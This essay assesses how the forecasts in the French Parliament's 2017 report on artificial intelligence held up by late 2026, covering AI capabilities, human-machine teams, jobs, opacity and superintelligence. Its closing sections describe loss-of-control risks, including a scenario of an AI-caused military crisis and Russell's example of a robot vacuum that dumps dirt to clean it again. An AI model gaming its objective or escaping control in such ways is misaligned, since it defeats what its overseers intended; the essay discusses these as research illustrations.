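# The French Parliament's 2017 report on artificial intelligence and how its forecasts have held up

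## What the report was and which of its statements can be scored

*Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (2017), by Claude de Ganay and Dominique Gillot, was the French Parliament's first general study of artificial intelligence (AI). De Ganay, a member of the National Assembly, and Gillot, a senator, were rapporteurs, members chosen to investigate a subject and draft the findings. They worked for OPECST, the joint office of the two chambers that assesses scientific and technological choices for legislators. The rapporteurs expected AI to assist people more than compete with them, dismissed the idea that superintelligence was imminent, and made fifteen proposals. By December 2026, readers can check what they wrote against nearly ten years of events.

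### How the report came about

A law of 8 July 1983 created the Office. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, the deputy who presided over it in 2016, said in OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 78* (2016) that its only purpose is to accompany, on the legislative side, the arrival of technologies in society. It can study only subjects that another parliamentary body refers to it, and the Senate's economic affairs committee asked for a study of AI on 29 February 2016. Two weeks later a computer program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, which the rapporteurs took as a sign that the request was well timed.

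The Office appointed de Ganay and Gillot on 18 May and examined their feasibility study on 28 June. Its rules require such a study before a full inquiry starts. In it, rapporteurs set out what is already known and judge whether they can get useful results in the time available. De Ganay and Gillot found that the Office had covered neighbouring subjects (robots and the law, big data in farming, digital health) but had never looked at AI as a whole, and that other public bodies had done little to fill the gap.

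Parliamentary work stopped at the end of February 2017 because of the coming elections, so de Ganay and Gillot had little more than six months to prepare the report. They called it exploratory and said that others should continue the work.

In September 2016 the rapporteurs went to Geneva, and to Arcachon for a seminar on the ethics of AI. In December they visited British institutions, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and met its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and its researcher Stuart Armstrong, who both study the risks of very capable machines. On 19 January 2017 they held a day of public hearings at the Senate. More than 97,000 people watched live on Facebook, a record for the chamber. Later that month they spent a week in the United States, where they visited Google, Facebook and Apple. They also visited OpenAI, then a foundation barely a year old, and the Future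 of Life Institute, the group behind a January 2015 open letter on the dangers of AI.

French researchers shaped the text more than anyone else. The rapporteurs repeatedly quote Raja Chatila, a roboticist who directed the Institut des systèmes intelligents et de robotique. They met several times with Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist who wrote *Le Mythe de la singularité*, and also met Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook. The selection leans towards sceptics of superintelligence. The chapter on the subject gives Armstrong a single sentence but includes some ten people who doubted that superintelligence was near or thought the whole idea confused.

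The feasibility study had listed nine possible fields of inquiry, and the rapporteurs kept five: public research, private research, philosophical and ethical questions, political and legal questions, and educational questions. They gave lower priority to economic and industrial questions, which were further from the Office's usual work. Medical uses appear mostly as illustrations because the rapporteurs thought medicine deserved its own report. They left out defence because its regulation is largely an international matter and military secrecy would have kept them from the facts. They covered only part of transhumanism, the movement that hopes to enhance human nature by technology. These choices limit what can be scored. The rapporteurs wrote almost nothing about autonomous weapons, which should count neither for nor against them, and their statements about jobs concern a subject to which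 they had given lower priority.

The Office adopted the report on 14 March 2017, unanimously according to *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence*, the English summary of April 2017. In the debate, the senator Bruno Sido, the Office's first vice-president, accepted every proposal except the fifth, on retraining workers, because he thought social and tax questions were outside the Office's remit. Gillot, speaking for herself, raised the idea of social contributions on machines that replace workers, which de Ganay opposed.

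### Artificial intelligence in early 2017

Deep learning was the leading method. A deep-learning system consists of many layers of simple calculating units, or artificial neurons. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result if the sum exceeds a threshold. In training, a program compares the system's output with the right answer, sends the error back through the layers and adjusts the weights, repeating this until the answers are good. Researchers had described this procedure by 1986, but data and fast processors became more plentiful in the 2010s. ImageNet, a collection on which researchers compared their image-recognition programs, held ten million labelled pictures by 2016. The rapporteurs conceded that no theory explained why such networks worked so well. The most prominent example was AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, a British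 company that Google had bought in 2014. It combined deep learning with random sampling and reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through rewards for good actions. On 15 March 2016 it completed a 4–1 win over the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game that many people had thought too subtle for a machine. But AlphaGo could only play Go and, as the rapporteurs pointed out, could not talk or tell a cat from a dog. No general-purpose chatbot existed. A working group of France's Académie des technologies was still recommending first customer-service chatbots for simple tasks, and in November 2016 a Japanese program failed for the fourth year running to win a place at the University of Tokyo. The transformer, the network design on which ChatGPT runs, appeared in June 2017, three months after the Office's vote.

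### The title and the terms

The three adjectives in the title also divide the fifteen proposals into groups. *Maîtrisée*, "controlled" in the English summary, means that AI should be as safe, transparent and fair as possible. *Utile* means that it should benefit everyone, in keeping with humanist values and after a broad public debate. The polemical term, *démystifiée*, reflects the rapporteurs' belief that public unease about AI came largely from unfounded catastrophic visions. They traced the alarm to the January 2015 open letter signed by 700 researchers and entrepreneurs, and wrote that no serious argument supported its warning. Gillot had a professional interest in this part of the work because she also chaired the national council for scientific, technical and industrial culture.

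Three further terms matter for the forecasts, and the rapporteurs handle them loosely.

The rapporteurs use "strong AI" (*IA forte*) to mean a general intelligence comparable to a person's, and very often a conscious one. They never define the term outright, but its meaning can be inferred from how they contrast it with weak AI, which performs particular tasks, and from the authorities they cite. Chatila says that a machine as intelligent as a person would first have to perceive itself, sense its surroundings, and draw meaning from a continuous flow of information in order to act. The rapporteurs also report, with sympathy, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room and uses a book of rules to answer written questions in Chinese. To people outside, the answers look like a fluent speaker's, but the person doesn't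 understand them. Searle concluded that a machine that follows rules can simulate a mind without having one.

The rapporteurs use "singularity" to mean the passage from weak AI to strong AI, which is narrower than the usual sense. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build still better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". The rapporteurs quote Good in a footnote but leave the intelligence explosion out of their definition.

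Superintelligence is a machine that surpasses people across the whole range of their abilities.

The rapporteurs call the near-term threat of superintelligence a fantasy, and a few lines later they explain that the fantasy concerns, in particular, algorithms that become conscious. Superintelligence and consciousness are separate questions, because a machine could outdo every mathematician and programmer without anybody being able to tell whether it is conscious. It is fair to score such statements only on what machines can do, since people can observe that.

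### How to score the statements

Most of the report describes the history of AI, its uses, French laboratories and what other governments had published. The forecasts are mainly in the summary, the chapter on the singularity, the proposals and the conclusion, and almost none of them has a date or a probability.

The rapporteurs instead use the phrase "short and medium term", without saying how long either lasts. They quote a lecture in which LeCun said that "in a few decades", when truly intelligent machines might be conceivable, people would have to ask how to align the values of machines with human values, and they call this a long-term question. If a few decades is the long term, then December 2026, less than ten years after the vote, falls within the short and medium term. If something the rapporteurs ruled out for that period has already happened, they were wrong, but if it has not,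 they may still turn out to be wrong, because the medium term has years left to run.

An expert's prediction counts as the rapporteurs' forecast only if they adopt it. The most precise dates in the chapter on the singularity come from Ray Kurzweil, the futurist and Google research director, who expected machines to rival human intelligence by 2020 and surpass it in 2045. The rapporteurs cite those dates in order to reject them, so neither counts as their forecast. François Taddéi, who directed a centre for interdisciplinary research, told them that teams of people and machines still performed best, citing chess as an example. The rapporteurs write that this idea of human-machine complementarity convinced them, and they repeat the claim about chess in their own voice, so it is their forecast as well as his. A statement made by only one rapporteur, such as Gillot's idea about social contributions,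 is attributed to that rapporteur alone.

Value judgements cannot be scored. The statement that progress in AI is "first and foremost beneficial" depends on how a reader weighs benefits against harms, so no event could settle it for everybody. The fifteen proposals are recommendations, which are neither true nor false, so the test is whether France or Europe acted on them.

What remains can receive one of five verdicts:

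- Borne out: events matched the statement in everything that matters to it.
- Partly borne out: one part of the statement held and another failed, or it held in some fields only.
- Contradicted: events went against the statement within the period it covers.
- Still open: the wording allows a test, but the period has not ended or the evidence points both ways.
- Too vague to score: the statement looks like a forecast, yet no event could count against it.

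Two sentences on human-machine complementarity show the difference between a statement that can be scored and one that can't. In the first, the rapporteurs write that a person and a machine together, which chess players call a "centaur", are *toujours* stronger than any machine. *Toujours* can mean "still" or "always", so the sentence is either a description of 2017 or a forecast, but both readings can be tested by having centaurs play machines. In the second, the rapporteurs say they believe in the "beautiful future" of complementarity between people and machines. This can't be scored because it includes nothing measurable, and an optimist could find support for it in almost any future.

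The rapporteurs wrote in their conclusion that their proposals should be debated again as discoveries and new uses emerged, and that the balance they had struck should be able to shift. They also asked for the Office to continue its work on AI in 2017 and 2018. Le Déaut replied at the adoption meeting that the members would first have to win re-election, and that somebody would have to refer the subject to them again.

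In July 2023 the governing bodies of both chambers, on the initiative of their presidents, Yaël Braun-Pivet and Gérard Larcher, asked the Office to study new developments in AI. According to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 198* (2024), the Office examined the resulting report on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) on 28 November 2024, and its president, Stéphane Piednoir, introduced the report as an extension of the 2017 work.

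## What AI would be able to do, and whether it would assist or replace people

When de Ganay and Gillot presented their findings to the Office, they described AI as a collection of very different techniques for tasks that were *toujours* ("still" or "always") very specialised.

### Specialised tasks

The report argued that winning at a board game is no evidence of general intelligence, and gave the example that AlphaGo could not tell cats from dogs, which any human beginner at Go can do. It was right about AlphaGo. Other programs could recognise cats in 2017, but no single program could do both.

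By 2026 such programs were ordinary consumer products. A university entrance exam gives some idea of their breadth, because it covers many subjects and human candidates sit the same papers. The Todai Robot, a Japanese program, had just failed its fourth attempt to get into the University of Tokyo when De Ganay and Gillot mentioned it in a passage on funding. The project had started in 2011 with a ten-year horizon, and they wanted French researchers to have that kind of time. It did make progress on individual papers. In 2019 an AI from the telecoms company NTT, which took part in the project, scored 185 out of 200 in written English on the national entrance test, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*.

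General chatbots then overtook it. LifePrompt, an AI company in Tokyo, has tested ChatGPT on the university's own exams several times. In 2024 ChatGPT failed all of them, according to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams*, and in 2025 it scored 38 out of 120 in mathematics for science candidates. In 2026 the company used a newer model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, and had teachers from a large preparatory school mark the written answers. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) reports that the model scored 503 out of 550 in science, with full marks in mathematics, and 452 in humanities, while the best human candidates scored 453 and 434. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 496 in science, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*. On the national test, ChatGPT answered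 97% of the questions correctly across 15 subjects, and its lowest result was 90% in Japanese (Kyodo News, *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*). Examiners had written the papers for that year's candidates, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

The rapporteurs made no prediction about the exam, so their report can't be judged on it separately. But a model that beats the best candidates in both science and humanities is not confined to very specialised tasks.

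Current models are still weak at some things people do well. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) put 544 easy questions to 18 models. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The set is harder than it looks, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required four correct answers out of four, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. This lower figure matters to anyone who wants to leave a machine unattended. Most of the fall would occur even if a model's errors were independent, since a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four in a row right about 89% of the time.

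Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. Models did worse on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people can solve. The best of the eight models tested solved only 65.6% of them, even with three tries at each.

AI in 2026 is uneven in a different way from the one the rapporteurs described. AlphaGo played Go superbly and could do nothing else, whereas a current model can do many things but fails unpredictably at some of them. "Very specialised" was an accurate description of AI in 2017, but later developments contradict it if it is read as a forecast that AI would stay that way.

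### Learning without labels

AI was narrow in 2017 because most systems learned by supervision. Somebody had to label thousands of pictures of cars before a program could recognise one, whereas children need no such labelling. De Ganay and Gillot quoted LeCun's inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, in which he said that there would be no truly intelligent machines until researchers solved unsupervised learning. He said this might take many years or several decades, but that nobody really knew. The rapporteurs were more doubtful than LeCun, writing that it was not certain anyone would succeed and that spending on the problem should therefore stay proportionate.

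For language, the solution turned out to be simple to describe. Take the sentence "The senator put the report back on the shelf". The training program hides the last word and feeds the rest to a neural network, which assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary: perhaps 30% to "table", 20% to "desk" and 5% to "shelf". The program then looks up the hidden word. It measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, here −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. After a small adjustment of the weights, "shelf" might get 6% next time, and the error would be 2.8. Each earlier word after the first can serve in the same way, so these nine words supply eight questions, and the answers come free with the text. (Real systems mostly work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.)

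This is called self-supervised learning. The network learns more than common phrases, because some words are hard to guess without relevant knowledge. For instance, to reliably predict the last figure in a worked sum, it has to be able to do the sum.

OpenAI trained its first GPT model on this principle in 2018, the year after the Office's vote. The rapporteurs record LeCun's view that the missing technique might be "predictive learning", which proved broadly right. After the long first stage of training, developers still usually refine a chatbot with answers that people have written or rated. But people no longer have to label most of the data, the work that the rapporteurs had hoped to see removed.

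LeCun himself does not think that text prediction has met his challenge. In late 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta, Facebook's parent company, to start his own company. He argued that text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching the world, and that machines need to learn from video how physical things behave. The poor results on pictures fit his argument, but the results in mathematics fit it less well. Kelly and colleagues note that AI had by then contributed to formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and it is hard to say in what sense the machines involved are not "truly intelligent".

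De Ganay and Gillot were right to repeat the view that learning without labels was the most important obstacle. But their own doubt about whether anyone would overcome it proved unfounded for language within a few years. Their advice to spend modestly would have kept France out of the decade's most productive line of research.

### People and machines together

The rapporteurs used games to argue that AI would assist people. They wrote that any free chess program could by then beat the world champion, but that chess and Go players had found that a "centaur", a human and a computer playing together, was stronger than any machine alone.

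For chess, the claim had some basis. From 2005, "freestyle" tournaments allowed any kind of computer help, and teams of people and programs beat strong programs that played alone. A person could compare the suggestions of several programs and steer the game towards positions the programs of the time evaluated poorly. But this worked only as long as the programs had weaknesses a person could see.

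In December 2017, nine months after the vote, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero did not play a centaur, so the match does not show whether a human can still improve a program's play. Correspondence chess provides better evidence, because its players may consult programs freely and can take days over a move. At the highest level, nearly every game now ends in a draw. This suggests that human judgement no longer adds much to a good program, since otherwise some players should be winning.

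The best evidence on the other side comes from Go. Researchers used another program to find a blind spot in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine learned to exploit it and won 14 games out of 15 without computer help during play. A person and a machine together had beaten a machine that no person could beat by ordinary means. But they did so by finding a defect, which differs from the steady partnership the rapporteurs had in mind.

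Games are a narrow basis for a claim about work in general. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) provide a much broader test in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They searched 5,126 papers and found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together did the same task. These experiments produced 370 separate results.

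They then compared the team with people alone, which measures whether AI helps people, and with whichever did better alone, people or AI. Only the second comparison tests what the rapporteurs wrote. Both are measured in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
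|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for tasks of deciding between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for tasks of creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

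On average, then, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. The results differed between two tasks in a single study. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

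The average is a rough guide because results varied enormously between experiments. About 85% of the experiments involved choosing from a fixed list, and a tenth involved writing, drawing or other open-ended work, where teams may well have an advantage. Only three experiments gave the AI just the parts of the job it was better at. Teams did slightly better in those, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone.

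Yet the rapporteurs' case has probably weakened since the experiments ended in mid-2023, because AI has improved a great deal while people have not. If the pattern in the last two rows of the table still holds, more and more tasks have moved from the row where teams win to the row where they lose.

The claim that a person with a machine is always stronger than the machine alone is therefore contradicted, at least for hotel reviews. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that people usually do better with AI than without it. That claim would have served De Ganay and Gillot almost as well, except that it gives an employer no reason to keep the person.

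### Jobs

The forecasts of job losses that de Ganay and Gillot collected varied widely. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. A 2016 study for the OECD estimated an average of 9% across its mostly rich member countries. The consultancy Roland Berger thought that digital technology could destroy three million French jobs by 2025. France's Conseil d'orientation pour l'emploi, an official advisory body, analysed occupations task by task and concluded in January 2017 that fewer than 10% of existing jobs were vulnerable enough to disappear, while the content of half might change considerably.

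De Ganay mistakenly told the Office that between 9% and 47% of jobs were forecast to disappear. The two studies had estimated how many jobs machines might threaten, not how many would disappear.

The rapporteurs advised against "techno-pessimism" and wrote that cooperation between people and machines "should be happy". They argued that the alarming studies covered only the losses, because destroyed jobs are easier to count in advance than new ones. They added that economists who looked back over thirty years of innovation had found that new products created more jobs than new processes removed. They admitted that the net balance was unknown, but said they were convinced that AI would eventually increase the total number of jobs and make work more skilled and more interesting, as long as workers could retrain.

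The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that in the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found a similar but milder pattern in France. Since late 2022, French firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

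So far this is much closer to the French advisory body's forecast than to Roland Berger's. It also shows a gap in the rapporteurs' analysis. They noticed that AI was already affecting radiologists and financial advisers as well as people in routine work, and they considered how the risk varied with skill, task and region, but not with age. If firms use AI for work they used to give to beginners, total employment can hold steady for years while young people are harmed most, and retraining is poorly suited to people who have not yet had a first job.

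The forecast that there would eventually be more jobs is still unresolved, because the rapporteurs gave no date and neither study finds a general collapse in employment. Their forecast of happy cooperation between people and AI is too vague to assess.

### Disappointment and opacity

The rapporteurs were calm partly because of AI's history. Enthusiasm for AI had twice given way to an "AI winter", in the 1970s and again in the 1990s. Before the first, researchers had promised too much, their methods had worked only in simple cases, and funders had cut their budgets. The rapporteurs called the mid-2010s a "spring" and concluded that past hopes and disappointments were a reason to keep expectations realistic. Gillot likewise told the Office that the best protection against disillusionment was to follow the technology continuously.

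No third AI winter had arrived by December 2026. One may still come, and because the warning had no date, it is too vague to score. It was misleading as practical advice, since a reader who believed it in 2017 would have expected far less progress than followed. The analogy with the 1970s also fits poorly now, because the pattern of failure has reversed. The early programs managed simple cases and failed at hard ones, whereas the models that Kelly and colleagues tested belong to a generation that contributes to mathematical research but miscounts coffee mugs.

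The rapporteurs were more accurate about the "black box" problem, that nobody could explain how a deep-learning system reached a particular result. They wrote that it remained entirely unsolved and made it a priority for public research. They also recommended choosing transparent methods, such as Bayesian networks, which work with explicit probabilities, wherever these performed equally well. That condition left the advice with little effect, because no transparent method has matched large neural networks in language and vision.

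Researchers have since begun to work out how AI models reach their answers. In 2025 a team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced some of the internal steps by which one of them answered questions. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas, which then led to one of Austin. But the team got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and even those accounts covered only part of what the model was doing. People who test models from the outside also have difficulty explaining why errors occur. *Humanity’s First Exam* locates most errors in visual perception without establishing what goes wrong there, and *HumanSightBench* warns that accuracy scores do not isolate the cause of an error.

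The judgement on opacity has held up, except that networks are no longer "entirely" opaque. Explanations may also be less useful to users than the rapporteurs supposed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams did not perform significantly better when the AI explained its suggestions. But De Ganay and Gillot also wanted transparency for other purposes, above all to find out why a system had failed or had discriminated against somebody, and these require an investigator to know what the network actually computed.

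## Superintelligence called a fantasy, and the report's own worry about losing control

De Ganay and Gillot made five statements about very capable machines, scattered over the summary, the chapter on the singularity, the proposals and the conclusion:

- The imminence of superintelligence in the short or medium term is "pure fantasy".
- In the long term, it is not certain that the threat is real.
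- Strong AI remains unlikely.
- Denying that strong AI is possible makes no sense.
- Calling strong AI imminent, or giving it a date, is just as unreasonable, because nobody can demonstrate it scientifically.

Most of these statements are consistent, because calling an event unlikely or a threat uncertain does not rule it out. But the rapporteurs also said that strong AI would not arrive soon, which they could not know if nobody can say when it will arrive.

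Perhaps the rapporteurs used "fantasy" only for people like Kurzweil, who gave dates with great confidence. On that reading they didn't contradict themselves, but they had no reason to strike superintelligence off the list of short- and medium-term risks. A risk belongs on such a list if it is likely enough and harmful enough to prepare for. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 20% chance of superintelligence within a century and has no idea when it would come. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is 2% for the first decade, and regulators of nuclear power plants worry about much smaller probabilities. To justify a lower figure, the rapporteurs needed a reason to think the early years were safer than the later ones.

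### Calculation and understanding

One of their reasons was philosophical. They wrote that catastrophists forget that human intelligence cannot be reduced to calculation, and leave out emotions and the intelligence of the body. The rapporteurs were arguing against computationalists, who think of the mind as a system that processes information by applying rules. De Ganay and Gillot named three critics of this view, John Searle, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, and were most impressed by Searle.

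In Searle's Chinese room argument, the person with the rule book answers like a fluent speaker. So Searle grants, for the sake of argument, that a machine could match people in everything an observer can check. He denies only that it would understand what it was doing. Even if he is right, a machine that understands nothing could still be very capable and harm people, so his argument is no reason to worry less about capable machines.

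Dreyfus and Penrose did make claims about what machines can do. Dreyfus argued that skilled people rely on bodily know-how that nobody can write down as rules, and Penrose that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no fixed set of rules can prove. The rapporteurs can't have fully accepted either argument, because they thought it made no sense to deny that strong AI was possible. Dreyfus's objection also doesn't apply well to deep learning, since nobody writes the rules a neural network follows. Mathematics, too, is now an unlikely place to find something only people can do. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

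The sociologist Dominique Cardon thought belief in strong AI was anthropomorphic because it projects human ways of reasoning onto machines. One could also call it anthropomorphic to assume that a machine would have to become conscious before it could be dangerous.

### What the experts thought

The technical argument was better. Following Chatila, the rapporteurs noted that robots could not yet understand their own actions or the effects of those actions, take initiatives, explore, or acquire new knowledge and abilities. Chatila thought the key might be the ability to reason about one's own reasoning and to assess oneself. If so much was missing and nobody knew how to supply it, strong AI within a few years was improbable. This is a good reason to assign less probability to the early years, and it makes the word "unlikely" defensible. It does not justify the word "fantasy", because a list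 of missing abilities shows how much work remains but not how long it will take.

LeCun wrote in July 2016 that many disaster scenarios came from people who did not know the field's current limits. In the same chapter, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, held that nobody could predict the date of strong AI, and Gérard Sabah, a member of the Académie des technologies, called detailed forecasts difficult and risky. The rapporteurs may have overestimated how much these two remarks supported them, because both count against confident predictions of a late date as much as an early one.

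Only Armstrong dissented, saying there was a risk that strong AI would come "sooner than expected". The chapter gives none of his reasons, although the rapporteurs cited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in a footnote.

### The letter of January 2015

De Ganay and Gillot were harshest about the open letter that had brought AI into public debate. They read it as warning of malicious drift (*dérive malveillante*) and found "no serious argument" for that warning. In the English summary, they added that the warning had no scientific basis.

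The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. It says that the potential benefits of AI are huge and that researchers should learn how to reap them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It calls for research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do", and it does not mention malicious machines. The rapporteurs accurately quoted the sentence about pitfalls in another chapter.

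The signatories included people working in AI. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre that the rapporteurs visited, lists all three founders of DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Suleyman) among the first to sign. LeCun also signed. Two of the experts whom de Ganay and Gillot cited against the alarm had therefore signed the letter they blamed for causing it.

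The signatories left the argument to a longer document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell drafted with Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. It notes that some researchers hope to build systems that learn with human-like breadth and surpass people in most cognitive tasks. It argues that if there is a non-negligible probability that they will succeed in the foreseeable future, some research on making such systems safe is worth doing now. Few people would claim with great confidence that the probability is negligible, because such claims have a bad record. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine", and in 1956 Britain's Astronomer Royal called interplanetary travel "utter bilge". The probability need not be high, either, since people sensibly insure houses that will probably never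 burn down. In a later version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) pointed out that Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours after Rutherford's remark.

The argument has weak points. Rutherford is a hand-picked example, and the history of AI is full of mistakes in the other direction. De Ganay and Gillot quoted Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus on half a century of broken promises, starting with Alan Turing's 1947 prediction of an intelligent computer by the end of the century. But errors in both directions are a reason to be less confident, which is all Russell and colleagues needed the record to show. They also had to assume that research done before the machines exist will be useful once they do, and in 2015 nobody knew whether it would be. And they argued only for a modest investment, so their argument could not justify panic. A reader might reject the argument for any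 of these reasons, but it is still a serious one, and the rapporteurs, who met Russell, were wrong to write that there was no serious argument.

They also offered little evidence that the letter had frightened anyone. They cited a 2016 IFOP poll in which 65% of French respondents worried about the growing autonomy of machines, but gave no earlier figure to compare it with.

De Ganay and Gillot wondered whether the big technology companies and Elon Musk were funding work on AI ethics as a "cloud of smoke" to hide more immediate problems, such as the use of personal data. They left the question open and gave the founders of these initiatives the benefit of the doubt. The suspicion was reasonable in general but doesn't fit Russell's document well, because he and his co-authors discussed unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy before they came to machines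 that surpass people. A risk can also be real even if a company has bad reasons for talking about it.

### The forecast in late 2026

Nobody had built a superintelligence in the rapporteurs' sense by December 2026. The best models surpassed most people in many subjects but still failed at some visual questions that people find easy.

Some of the people who signed the letter in 2015 now expect machines with human-level abilities very soon. Hassabis thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, will arrive within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Both men helped to found a company that builds AI,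 and have an interest in its prospects. Their forecasts are about what the rapporteurs called strong AI, but don't cover consciousness. Superintelligence would be a further step, though it might follow quickly if Good was right that clever machines would design cleverer ones.

Yoshua Bengio, who also signed the letter, was more guarded. In the second *International AI Safety Report* (2026), he and more than a hundred other experts judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to escape human control permanently, but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. LeCun is still sceptical, and his new company is developing alternatives to models trained mainly on text.

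The literal forecast, that superintelligence would not come in the short or medium term, is still open. It has held for almost ten years, but it may soon prove wrong if Hassabis and Legg are right. The statement that strong AI is unlikely is also open, because it has no date. The statement that the long-term threat is "not certain" is too vague to score, since no event could count against it.

Worrying about superintelligence could be rational even if it was unlikely to arrive soon, just as it is sensible to insure a house that probably won't burn down this year. In 2017 de Ganay told the Office about a French association that called attempts to create superhuman AI illegitimate and dangerous, and wanted a worldwide ban on all AI research. He took it as a sign of a climate of anxiety, since France seemed to be the only country with such a group. The Future of Life Institute has since collected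 more than 134,000 signatures for a September 2025 statement calling for a narrower ban, on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The signatures are not evidence of danger, but together with the forecasts from DeepMind's founders, they make it very hard to maintain that only the uninformed could take the idea of superintelligence seriously.

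### What the Office wrote in 2024

The Office returned to the subject after ChatGPT arrived. In *ChatGPT, et après ?*, the summary of the second inquiry, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) wrote that general AI surpassing human abilities "remains an uncertain hypothesis". They called its scientific foundations fragile and gave the example of scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's errors decrease as developers add data and computing power. This is fair, because nobody has a theory that guarantees the trend will continue. But it may still continue, and the summary gives no probability for either outcome.

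They contrasted Musk, who feared that AI could threaten humanity's existence, with LeCun, who thought that AI was still very far from the singularity because it had no common sense and no real capacity for autonomous action. Setting an entrepreneur against a scientist was odd, because some of the most prominent scientists in the field shared Musk's fear. Sabatou and colleagues noted that the 2024 Nobel prize in physics had gone to AI researchers. One of the two winners was Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers.

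The Office had softened its language. It now treated superintelligence as an uncertain hypothesis rather than a pure fantasy, and it placed existential risk under a heading about threats to security. Yet the summary opened with a spectre that feeds "irrational anxieties", the same phrase as in 2017. The three members did not say that their predecessors had been wrong, and the Office's position barely changed in substance.

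### Loss of control without ill will

De Ganay and Gillot took a different tone in their chapter on technical questions, some way from their discussion of the singularity. They wrote that besides hacking, which is intentional, there is the problem of losing control of AI systems, and that researchers should work on it.

Their example was French research on a military crisis caused by AI systems, which Thierry Berthier, a specialist in cyberdefence, had been conducting since 2016 with Ganascia and the strategist Olivier Kempf. The three assumed what they called a weak form of malicious drift, in which the AI has no wish to harm anyone and does not understand its surroundings or its own activity. They gave it only abilities that already existed or were under development, notably in programmes of DARPA, the American defence research agency. The danger in their scenario comes from a chain of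 human decisions and automatic mechanisms that may each be harmless alone but can become dangerous in combination.

The rapporteurs found no serious argument in the letter for the risk of "malicious drift", but here they described one. Ganascia, that argument's co-author, was a leading critic of the singularity. He evidently saw no conflict between the two positions, and there is none, because a machine can escape control without being conscious, superintelligent or hostile.

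Russell and his co-authors had made much the same point with a robot vacuum cleaner. If engineers tell the robot to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The robot does exactly what the engineers specified, but they should have specified a clean floor. Russell and his co-authors distinguished this from failures in which the specification is right but the engineers made a false assumption about the world, and neither kind requires any ill will on the machine's part.

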